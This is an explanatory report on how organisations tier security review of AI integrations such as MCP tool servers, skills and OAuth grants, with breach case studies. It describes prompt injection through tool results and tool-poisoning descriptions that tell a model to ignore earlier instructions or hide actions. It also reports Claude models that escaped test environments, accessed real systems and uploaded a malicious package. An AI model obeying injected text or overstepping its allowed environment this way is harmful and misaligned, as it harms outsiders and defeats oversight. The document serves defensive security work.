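# Allocating limited safety review across many AI tools and integrations

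## What are these integrations, and why can't each get a full review?

Companies that build or use AI systems connect them to programs and services that other people made. The language model in such a system only produces text, so it needs something outside itself to look up an invoice, change a file or send an email. An *integration* is any outside tool, service or model connected to an AI system or to the organisation that runs it. Integrations receive company data, and many can act in company accounts, so security teams try to examine them before anyone connects them. A large company may have hundreds, and public catalogues hold tens of thousands, so teams usually sort integrations into *tiers*, groups whose members all get the same depth of review. Every integration gets *screening*, a quick and mostly automated check, and a few also get a *full review*, a close examination by people.

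### Kinds of integration

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, is the common standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an AI system, usually over MCP; some products call this a "connector". A server might offer a single tool that returns the weather, or thirty that read and write a customer database. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

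A *skill* is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads to do a kind of task. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps instead of answering once.) Most skills are small. Of the roughly 767,000 that *SkillsBench* (2026) covered, 59.9% consist of a single file, and the median set of instructions is about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages. But a small skill can still rely on outside systems, and 42% of the skills in the sample that *@skills* (2026) classified need an account with an external service.

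Some integrations never appear in the model's list of tools. An *OAuth grant* is a standing permission that lets one service act in a user's account on another service without the password. Its *scope* is what the grant allows, such as reading a calendar or sending mail. An employee who clicks Allow when a note-taking assistant requests access to the company's email has created an integration, which keeps working even when the employee is not.

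Vendors also add AI features to software that a company already owns. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of Slack Code, which Salesforce launched in August 2026. A user tags a coding agent into a chat, and the agent reads the conversation, writes code and submits the change to the company's repository.

Other firms' models count as integrations too. When an application calls one over the internet, all the data it sends to the model leaves the company. The company can keep the data in-house by downloading a model and running it itself, but the model's behaviour still comes from training that the company did not do and cannot inspect by opening the file.

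### One request, there and back

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an assistant to find the unpaid invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper, and send a reminder. The company has connected two tool servers, one for its accounting system and one for email. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the three roles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP): the *host* is the AI application, the *client* is the connector inside it, and the *server* is the program that offers the tools. The exchange follows the current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

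The client first requests a list of tools from each server. Each tool is listed with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out its inputs. The host puts these lists into the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the bookkeeper's request.

The model then picks the accounting tool and fills in its inputs. The server first receives company data at this step, and the tool's schema largely determines how much. If the schema only has a field for the supplier's name, the server receives "Harlow Paper", but if it also has a field for background, the server may receive a summary of the whole conversation.

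At this point the application can pause and show the call to the bookkeeper. Under the specification, there *should* always be a human able to deny a tool call, but "should" marks a recommendation that an application may ignore. If the call goes ahead, the server runs its code with whatever access it has, such as a token for the accounting system or a place inside a private network. A local server runs on the bookkeeper's laptop under the bookkeeper's identity and inherits access to the files there, as Padilla notes. None of this work is visible to the client, which receives only the result.

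The result comes back, usually as text, and the client passes it to the model. The model reads the amount owed, calls the email tool and reports that the reminder has been sent. People tend to forget about this return step, which puts text from the accounting server in the same context as the bookkeeper's instruction. If that text includes a line such as "also forward the last ten invoices to this address", the model may obey by using the email tool, even if the accounting server has no permission to send email. A March 2026 post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), concluded that risk is a property of the session, the whole set of tools in use together. For the same reason, reviewers try to estimate *reachable loss*, the harm an attacker could do from a compromised integration, counting every system it leads to.

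A skill's instructions go straight into the model's context, and the agent carries them out with tools it already has.

### What a full review examines

Reviewers first check who supplies a tool. A listing in a *registry*, a public catalogue from which people find and install tool servers or skills, is only limited evidence of this. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security vendor SafeDep, explains that the official MCP registry holds descriptions and installation instructions, while the code is kept in other package stores. Publishers prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, but they can still choose a name that resembles a famous one. Popularity does not show that a server is official either, because several leading servers are unofficial, as *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) found. Checking identity catches lookalikes and abandoned projects,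 but not a genuine supplier whose systems an attacker has entered.

The reviewer next compares the permissions the integration requests with those its job requires. A calendar assistant that requests permission to send mail fails this check. The reviewer also checks whether the server attaches the user's own access token to requests it sends to other services, as some do, because those services' logs then attribute the server's actions to the user. A server may label its tools as read-only, for example, but the specification requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server, and the reviewer should do the same.

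A full review also means reading the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned source files from 13,051 repositories for eight kinds of weakness, including commands built from unchecked input, carelessly stored passwords and servers open to the network with no authentication. The collection averaged about 19 files per repository, with a cap of 40, which gives a rough sense of how much a reviewer would have to read. The reviewer has to trace each input from where it enters the tool to wherever it ends up, because the same line can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another.

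When the source code is closed, or the running server may differ from its published code, the reviewer tests the server's behaviour. In one of Padilla's cases, a document-processing server offered a tool that fetched any web address it received. Padilla gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines can get their own credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere, and Padilla took the delay as a sign that the server could reach an internal address that should be closed to outsiders. The maintainers fixed the flaw by restricting the tool to an approved list of sites.

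A tool with clean code can still have a hostile description. Security researchers use the term *tool poisoning* for instructions hidden in a tool's description that are addressed to the model, not the user. Kraishan's search patterns look for orders to disregard earlier instructions, conceal an action from the user, or read a file of credentials before doing anything else. A reviewer has to read every description in full, and has to get it from the source code or the running server because the official registry does not store tool definitions.

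Reviewers assess data handling mostly by reading documents and asking questions to learn where the supplier stores the data it receives, how long it keeps it, who else gets it, and whether anyone trains models on it. Testing helps a little, since some servers leak credentials in their error messages, but much of the assessment depends on contracts and how far the reviewer believes them.

In the remaining step, the reviewer looks for harm that can happen without an attacker. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites agents in ordinary use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. These agents had tools for irreversible actions, so the reviewer lists every tool that deletes, pays, sends or publishes, and checks whether a person must confirm the action and whether anyone can undo it.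 The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server stop mid-call to ask the user, and the database company Supabase named queries that would delete data as one use for this. This step matters more than it did because tools that change something, rather than only read or reason, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Stein.

Even a thorough review covers only one version of an integration on one day. Changes to the integration after the review are called *drift*. An organisation can guard against drift, and against whatever the reviewer missed, with *containment*, which means limits on what an integration can do that hold whether or not anyone reviewed it.

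### Who does the reviewing

A *platform* is a company or project that lists or distributes integrations to others. It can review an integration once for all its users, and it can refuse to list it. But it cannot know whether a given customer will connect a spreadsheet tool to a list of lunch orders or to the payroll.

A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system and decides which integrations to connect. It knows its own data, the scopes it will grant and the other tools that will share the session, all of which affect reachable loss. It often cannot see the source code and has to trust the supplier's answers.

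The supplier is best placed to find a flaw because it has the code, the engineers who wrote it and the logs, but it also wants to make the sale. Many suppliers are not companies. Most of the server authors Padilla reported flaws to were individual developers, and many had no security contact. Some patched within a day, while others did not answer for weeks.

Approval by one of these parties does not replace approval by the others. Even if a platform has checked a server for malicious code, the deployer still has to decide whether that server should have access to payroll data.

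### How many there are

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that the official MCP registry grew from 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July. Kraishan counted 21,643 in August. Skills have multiplied even faster. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two outside crawls of a single marketplace, which found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. That study scanned skills automatically, but the cost of scanning still limited it to a sample.

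Raw counts overstate the problem because many published projects are unfinished or dead. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) gathered 17,630 marketplace entries and judged 49.1% of them valid. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 distinct GitHub repositories that mention the protocol, of which 33,319 remained after they dropped empty, inactive and toy projects. That is still a lot, and somebody has to look at a dead project before ruling it out.

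Use is far more concentrated than supply. Among 2,874 servers that Rosenblat and colleagues examined, the ten most popular held 45.7% of all GitHub stars (a star is a user's public bookmark), and the top tenth held 88.3%. Stein's download figures show the same pattern. Servers from registered companies, which Stein classes as official, offer under 5% of public tools (8,469 of 177,436) but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Both measures are rough, because people star projects they never run and Stein had download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers.

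Downloads of skills and models are similarly uneven. On the marketplace skills.sh, 89% of 89,280 skills had fewer than 86 downloads, according to *SkVM* (2026), while a handful had between ten thousand and a million. On ClawHub, another marketplace, *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that fewer than a tenth of 26,502 skills had passed 1,000 downloads. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held about two million by the time of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 49.6% of the site's downloads to 2,875 models. In this pattern, called the *long tail*, a few integrations get most of the use while thousands get very little each.

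Padilla, an independent researcher, contacted servers directly to see details of the tail that catalogues cannot show. Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven public sources in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, and confirmed 640 distinct production servers by completing an MCP exchange with each. A suite of active tests on 414 of these servers led to 68 vulnerability reports. Across the 640 servers, 687 tools advertised the ability to run operating-system commands with no credential required.

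Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but some of those used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the third run, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers, about 23%, had tools that needed no credential of any kind. The sample also leans towards open servers, because servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error were not tested.

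Padilla also measured turnover and found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers confirmed in the third run were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to preview versions, restarts, test runs and developers' laptops going offline, which suggests that much of the tail consists of experiments never meant to last. The study covers only servers reachable from the internet, and its 640 servers are a small part of the 21,000 or so that the scanning company Censys detected in May 2026. Turnover would probably be much lower on a sensible deployer's approved list. But on a platform that accepts whatever people submit, a reviewer who needs a week per server could often finish the report after the server had disappeared.

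### Integrations that nobody approved

Often nobody asks for a review, though all of this assumes that someone does. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, treats well-intentioned employees as the most important case by volume. These employees install an agent to get more done, do not hide it, and may not know that a policy exists. The study also describes developers who write their own agent as a short script. Such a script has no product name, installer or signature, so an ordinary software inventory has nothing to match it against.

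Connecting an agent to company systems can take one click. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), which reads like vendor marketing but gives specifics, describes several ways to do it. An employee may approve an OAuth request, and if the company lets staff consent to outside apps, "that's the whole process". The agent may log in with the employee's saved password, in which case it looks like the employee to the application. Or the employee may create a long-lived key and paste it in.

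Teams do this as well as individuals. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how a team can set up an internal tool server in an afternoon, and an organisation can have dozens within a few months. Some have no authentication because their builders thought of them as internal, others share one key among all callers, and there is no way to revoke a departing person's access to all of them at once. None of these servers appears in a public registry. Jeremiah Lowin, who created a widely used toolkit for building tool servers, told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, that many companies are launching servers, "but not publicly". He estimated that perhaps ten public servers are heavily used.

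The available figure for AI features inside purchased software comes from Reco, a security company that sells a product for this problem. Reco reports, through The Hacker News, that about 1,280 third-party products in the environments it studied now embed AI, and that about 282 of them are behind single sign-on, the central login through which a company would normally see them. The total covers every environment in the study, so it doesn't show what one company should expect. Even without the figure, it is plausible that these features miss review, because a feature that arrives in a product update doesn't go through a purchasing decision, when someone would have asked for one.

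An integration that isn't on the list gets no review, whatever tier it would have belonged to, so compiling the list is the first part of the work.

### The cost of reviewing everything

Most UK businesses do not review their suppliers. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted from August to December 2025, 15% of businesses reported reviewing the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% the risks from their wider supply chain, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Among large businesses, 48% reported reviewing the risks from immediate suppliers, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. The questions cover suppliers of every sort, but a firm that reviews none of them is unlikely to be reviewing its tool servers.

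These percentages don't measure hours, so the following calculation assumes that a full review takes 20 hours, enough to read a couple of dozen source files, run the server in isolation, go through its descriptions and permissions, and question the supplier. It also assumes that a reviewer works 1,650 hours a year.

Bharti's figures imply net growth of about 174 servers a day in the official registry. At 20 hours per server, reviewing each day's additions would take about 3,490 hours, so keeping pace would require about 770 people employed all year. Reviewing the 18,966 servers already listed at the end of July would take another 230 reviewer-years. If half the entries were junk that a reviewer could dismiss at a glance, both numbers would halve, but the work would still far exceed what anyone spends on a free public catalogue.

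A deployer reviews only the integrations it connects. At 20 hours per review, a hypothetical company with 500 integrations would need 10,000 hours, or about six reviewers working for a year. The table shows how the total changes with the assumed length of a review.

| Assumed hours per review | Hours needed for one day's new registry entries | Hours needed for 500 integrations | Reviewers for a year (500 integrations) |
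|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 870 | 2,500 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3,490 | 10,000 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 6,980 | 20,000 | 12.1 |

The one-hour row is plausible. A competent person can read a two-page skill in minutes, so a company whose 500 integrations were mostly such skills could look at every one. The 42% that lead to an outside service are harder to review because the reviewer must also examine a supplier, a set of permissions and a data policy.

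Some deployers could fully review every integration. A large bank could hire six reviewers if it thought the work worth the money, but a firm of 200 people could not. Even the bank would not be finished after a year, because new requests keep coming and, as Bharti found, about 12% of registry entries change their published record within 30 days. Servers have also become easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. The number of servers is therefore less and less limited by how many people can write them, while a full review still takes a person's time.

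Because a small share of servers has most of the stars, an obvious way to save time is to review only the most popular ones. In Rosenblat and colleagues' sample, the top tenth is about 287 servers, which together have 88.3% of the stars. Full reviews of those would take 5,740 hours. Reviewing the other 2,587 would take nearly 52,000 more hours and cover the remaining 11.7%. A reviewer who went by popularity alone would never reach the less popular ones.

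## How have attackers come in through suppliers that seemed unimportant?

Companies also rank suppliers by how much they pay each one, or by how badly their own work would suffer without it. Since 2013, attackers have repeatedly come in through suppliers that would probably have ranked low on both measures. Public accounts of these intrusions seldom include the victim's ranking of the supplier, so readers usually have to infer it from the supplier's work.

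### Target and its refrigeration contractor, 2013

Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania, worked mostly for supermarkets, but also for the US retail chain Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs how attackers got into Target through Fazio. The staff relied on press reports and security firms' analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the story are still guesswork.

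Fazio could log in to Target's network remotely to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. A former member of Target's security team thought Fazio very likely did this through Ariba, the billing system for outside suppliers. The worst thing someone with Fazio's login could do seemed to be sending a false invoice.

At least two months before the breach, attackers emailed malware to Fazio and stole its login. Fazio was using the free version of an anti-malware program, which is meant for home users and doesn't watch for threats in real time. Fazio may also have been easy to find. The journalist Brian Krebs found Target's supplier pages through ordinary web searches, and hidden data in the files on those pages gave clues to the layout of Target's internal network.

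The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November 2013. The staff could not establish how the attackers got from the billing system to the checkout terminals. The former security employee believed that the supplier portal was not fully isolated from the rest of the network, and outside analysts suspected that the attackers had used a default account in an IT management product. By 30 November most of Target's terminals were running a program that copied card details from memory, where they were briefly unencrypted.

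The attackers stole data on about 40 million credit and debit card accounts, along with the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million people. In total, the theft affected as many as 110 million customers.

Target had chances to stop the attack after the attackers were inside. Its FireEye intrusion-detection software sent urgent alerts each time they installed the program that carried the data out, and its antivirus software flagged the same server. The security team did not act on the alerts, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Responding to the alerts would have helped, as would a closer review of Fazio.

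A ranking by spending or importance would probably have put a refrigeration contractor near the bottom, far below the firms that process card payments. Some evidence supports this inference. A former Target vendor manager said the company rarely required two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) from its "low-level contractors". The card industry's security standard did require it for remote access to payment networks, but Ariba was not technically part of one. Target therefore seems to have set login requirements by a contractor's standing, even though the refrigeration contractor's login led to the same network as everyone else's.

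### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, from the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their customers, sales and support requests. The connections used OAuth, so Drift held tokens that let it read each company's Salesforce data without a password. Some companies also connected their email through an integration called Drift Email.

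Google's threat intelligence team described the attack in Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to query the Salesforce data of one company after another. The group did not need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid. Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the group got them.

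The published queries show that the group first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce. It then requested details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and support cases in batches of up to 10,000. A Google analyst told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that the group had automated the theft with a Python program.

After copying the data, the group searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that finding such credentials was the campaign's main purpose. Support cases are a good place to look because people often paste in whatever they think the support engineer will need. The group deleted its query jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could still check what it had requested.

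The same analyst told the security news site CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its email and document service for companies. Google then advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

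A Drift Email token gave access only to mailboxes that someone had specifically connected, while a Salesforce token gave access to data on users, customers and support cases across the company. A supplier list with a single line for "Drift" would not have shown this difference.

There is no public ranking of Drift by its customers, but they probably placed it in a low or middle tier. If a website's chat tool like Drift breaks for a week, visitors can fill in a form instead. Those customers would surely have ranked Salesforce near the top, and Drift could read much of the data held there.

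### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In 2026, attackers reached some of its customers' secrets through an AI product that Vercel had not bought.

The product was Context.ai's AI Office Suite, launched in June 2025. It was a self-service consumer product whose AI agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications through another company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

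Context.ai was a customer of Vercel rather than a supplier. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called it an "AI platform customer" in a statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack. So Vercel's purchasing department probably wouldn't have found Context.ai on its list of suppliers.

#### What the employee had granted

When the employee connected the suite to Google Workspace, they granted "Allow All" permissions. According to *Security Update*, Vercel's own settings also appear to have let one employee grant such broad access to a company account. Broad grants often cover email, files and calendars, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). They also keep working after the user changes their password, and companies rarely check them after an employee approves them.

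#### How the attackers got the token

The Vercel breach probably began in February 2026. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved logins, infected a Context.ai employee's computer after the employee looked for cheats for the online game Roblox. The stolen logins included those for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock, which sells data on such infections, had no other infection on record for Context.ai and judged it "highly probable" that this one had started the breach.

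That is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't trace the attacker from the laptop to the next step. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites CyberScoop among its sources, but CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* attributes the finding to Hudson Rock too. The account in Context.ai's 19 April statement starts a month later and doesn't mention the malware.

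Older accounts give a much earlier start date for the compromise. Trend Micro first dated it to June 2024, which would mean it lasted 22 months. On 21 April 2026, Trend Micro corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months.

In March, someone broke into Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and told a customer it had identified as affected. It also closed the cloud environment and shut down the consumer product. It did not learn until April, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably also copied its users' OAuth tokens, which gave access to accounts at other companies.

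#### From one account to customers' secrets

According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not disclosed exactly how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, passwords found in email or documents, or another connected tool.

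Once inside, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' *environment variables*, the named values a program reads when it runs, such as its database's address and password. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which hid its value once saved. But the setting was off by default, so a developer who added a payment key without turning it on left the key readable to anyone with enough internal access.

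The attacker read variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read variables marked as sensitive, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. This doesn't prove that nobody read them, but it suggests the setting worked for customers who used it.

#### What Vercel and its customers lost

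Vercel called the number of affected customers "quite limited", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), but gave no figure. Check Point Research (2026) reported that the losses also included employee information and internal logs.

A breach that affects few customers can still expose many secrets. Trend Micro estimates that a typical Vercel project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 there. Not all of them are credentials, but any that are could let the attacker into another system, such as a database, a payment service or an account with an AI company, even if the customer had never heard of Context.ai.

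The one report of early misuse comes from a Vercel customer, who posted that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach. The customer said the key existed only in Vercel. The post doesn't show that Vercel knew anything on 10 April.

The Hacker News reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group, offered the stolen data for $2 million. The seller claimed to have source code and about 580 employee records. CyberScoop reported that Austin Larsen of Google thought the seller was probably an impostor, and nobody has verified the full list of claimed data. Vercel, working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. These include Next.js, and a malicious version of it could have reached a very large number of other companies.

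Later in April, Vercel found a few more accounts that the same attacker had compromised, and a few customer accounts that had been compromised separately. According to Vercel's bulletin, last updated when the company closed the incident on 16 October 2026, the separate compromises do not appear to have started on Vercel's systems and are not evidence of an earlier incident there. Some news reports instead described them as an earlier breach of Vercel.

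Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected AI had sped up the attackers' work, given how fast they moved and how well they knew Vercel's product. Trend Micro points out that the speed could have other explanations, since ordinary scripts are fast too.

#### Where the suite would have ranked

The AI Office Suite would probably not have had a tier. This is an inference from the fact that Vercel had no contract with Context.ai for anyone to review. If somebody had put the suite on a list, it would have gone at the bottom, as a tool for making slides with perhaps one user and little or no cost. Vercel later described it as a "small, third-party AI tool" with hundreds of users across many organisations.

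The two companies blamed each other, and each was partly right. Context.ai lost the token, but Vercel let an employee grant that much access without anyone else's approval and left customers' secrets readable unless the customers opted out.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026

The next case was a test of a kind Anthropic had agreed to in advance. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. It was working under a programme that lets outside researchers probe Anthropic's systems and report what they find, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Washington Post broke the story after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report.

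The suppliers in this case made ordinary business software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Through these suppliers, Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the suppliers or described the flaws, so each product's permissions are unknown.

Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the business software when that failed. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral counted only the time spent on the approach that worked. If so, the business software was a much easier way in.

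Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed how much it mattered. A spokesperson said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The company said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Post's story, Anthropic also said the systems held some business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records, but not customers' messages to Anthropic's models, the models' answers, the company's AI code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and it informed federal officials.

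Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Outsiders can't settle this from a draft report, and neither side is neutral, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

The Post also showed the draft to Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connected third-party applications are hard for everyone to manage, but Anthropic could have done better.

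The tier is harder to guess here than for Fazio or Context.ai. Many companies would give software that holds salaries a fairly high tier, but they might not do the same for a tool that transcribes meetings. An AI developer that ranked suppliers by importance would probably have put both below the cloud companies that run its models. That inference is weak because the products are unnamed, and the test is better evidence of how quickly AI agents can find such a route than of how Anthropic ranked its suppliers.

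### The testing supplier that three AI developers shared

A supplier can also cause harm without an outside attacker. In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same testing vendor, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

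Tests of this kind measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The testers give the model targets in an isolated environment and encourage it to attack them. They therefore have access to a capable model, sometimes an unreleased one, and have to make sure it can't reach anything outside that environment.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced on its *Security* news page three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. It later added a fourth. In its September assessment, the company explained that the models had been told the environment was a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

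The supplier was not necessarily the only cause. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with the task. A better check of the test environment would have prevented the access, but it would not have changed how the models behaved once they had it. The three developers shared a vendor, but that doesn't prove that their incidents all had the same cause.

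The people harmed were outsiders whose systems the models entered. Ranking suppliers by importance would miss that harm, because it measures what the developer would lose if the supplier stopped work. We can only infer how a testing firm would rank, but it would probably be very low by spending, because computing power costs far more, and might be higher by importance, because the firm handles unreleased models.

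Each developer would also have seen only its own contract. If three companies each check the same supplier lightly because it is a small part of their own business, nobody has checked it as thoroughly as its combined role across all three warrants.

### Other intrusions in 2026

The same pattern appears in cases with less public detail. In April, analytics data from Rockstar Games reportedly leaked through an earlier security incident at its supplier Anodot (TechNadu, *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*). In early November, three companies that sell services to software developers, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed hacks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects them with a wave of attacks in which hackers steal access tokens for AI services, which let them run models at someone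 else's expense.

That gives attackers a reason to target small suppliers, even ones with no interesting data, because a stolen token for an AI service is worth money by itself. Some attackers publish malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, or make a trusted tool malicious through an update, without breaking into a supplier at all.

### Old access and hidden reach

In the three cases with a documented route, the attackers used access that someone had set up for a legitimate purpose and that still worked while nobody was monitoring it. Fazio's login was still useful at least two months after the theft. The Drift tokens worked for 12 days after the attackers first used them. The Vercel employee's grant could have been up to nine months old when the attacker stole the token.

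Access like this is easy to forget because nobody has to renew it, and the person who approved it may have stopped using the tool. It can also last longer than the logs of its use, which many Google Workspace plans keep for only six months by default, according to Trend Micro. A company that discovered year-old misuse might be unable to reconstruct how it began.

The access was also much larger than the tool's job would suggest, for a different reason in each case. At Target, the contractor's permission was narrow, but the billing system probably had a path to the rest of the network. Drift's permission covered customer records, as one would expect of a sales tool, but those records contained passwords and keys. At Vercel, the permission itself was too broad, and it applied to a work account that the attacker could use to get into other systems.

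The suppliers could not have told their customers most of this. Fazio did not know how Target had divided its network, and Salesloft did not know what people had typed into 700 companies' support cases. A reviewer who sent Fazio a security questionnaire might have learned about the free anti-malware program, but would have had to ask Target's own network engineers to learn that the billing system led to the checkout terminals.

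## How strongly do those cases count against tiering?

Intrusions like those at Target and Vercel suggest a simple argument against tiering:

1. Attackers got in through suppliers that the victims had ranked low, or would have.
2. A closer review of those suppliers would have stopped them.
3. Low-ranked suppliers therefore deserve more review than they get.

Even if the first two statements are true, the third does not follow. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers can only give its low tier more hours by taking them from the high tier. It therefore needs to know what those hours were achieving in the high tier, and the cases contain no information about that.

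### Where breaches start and where review helps

Suppose a firm has 500 suppliers in two tiers, with these invented risks:

| | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 20 | 480 |
| Yearly chance that each causes a breach | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected breaches a year | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Share of expected breaches | 29% | 71% |

About 71% of the breaches come through the low tier because it is 24 times as large, even though each low-tier supplier is a tenth as risky. Even if the firm had ranked every supplier correctly, it would expect about 14 breaches over ten years, roughly ten of them through low-tier suppliers.

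The best way to allocate review hours depends on how much risk one more hour removes. Suppose a 20-hour full review prevents 30% of the breaches a supplier would otherwise cause. Reviewing the whole high tier then takes 400 hours and prevents 0.12 breaches a year, or 0.3 per 1,000 hours of review. Reviewing the whole low tier takes 9,600 hours and prevents 0.29 breaches a year, or 0.03 per 1,000 hours.

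The comparison favors the low tier if the firm has already examined its high-tier suppliers so thoroughly that another 20 hours on each would prevent only 2% of their breaches. Those hours would then prevent 0.02 breaches per 1,000. The 71% is the same in both situations, so the firm can't use it to tell which one it is in.

The example also treats all breaches as equally bad. If a high-tier breach costs five times as much on average, the low tier accounts for only 32% of the expected loss. The percentages in the example are also fixed, whereas attackers may move towards suppliers that nobody checks.

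### What the published statistics count

The best-known figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that third parties were involved in 48% of more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data.

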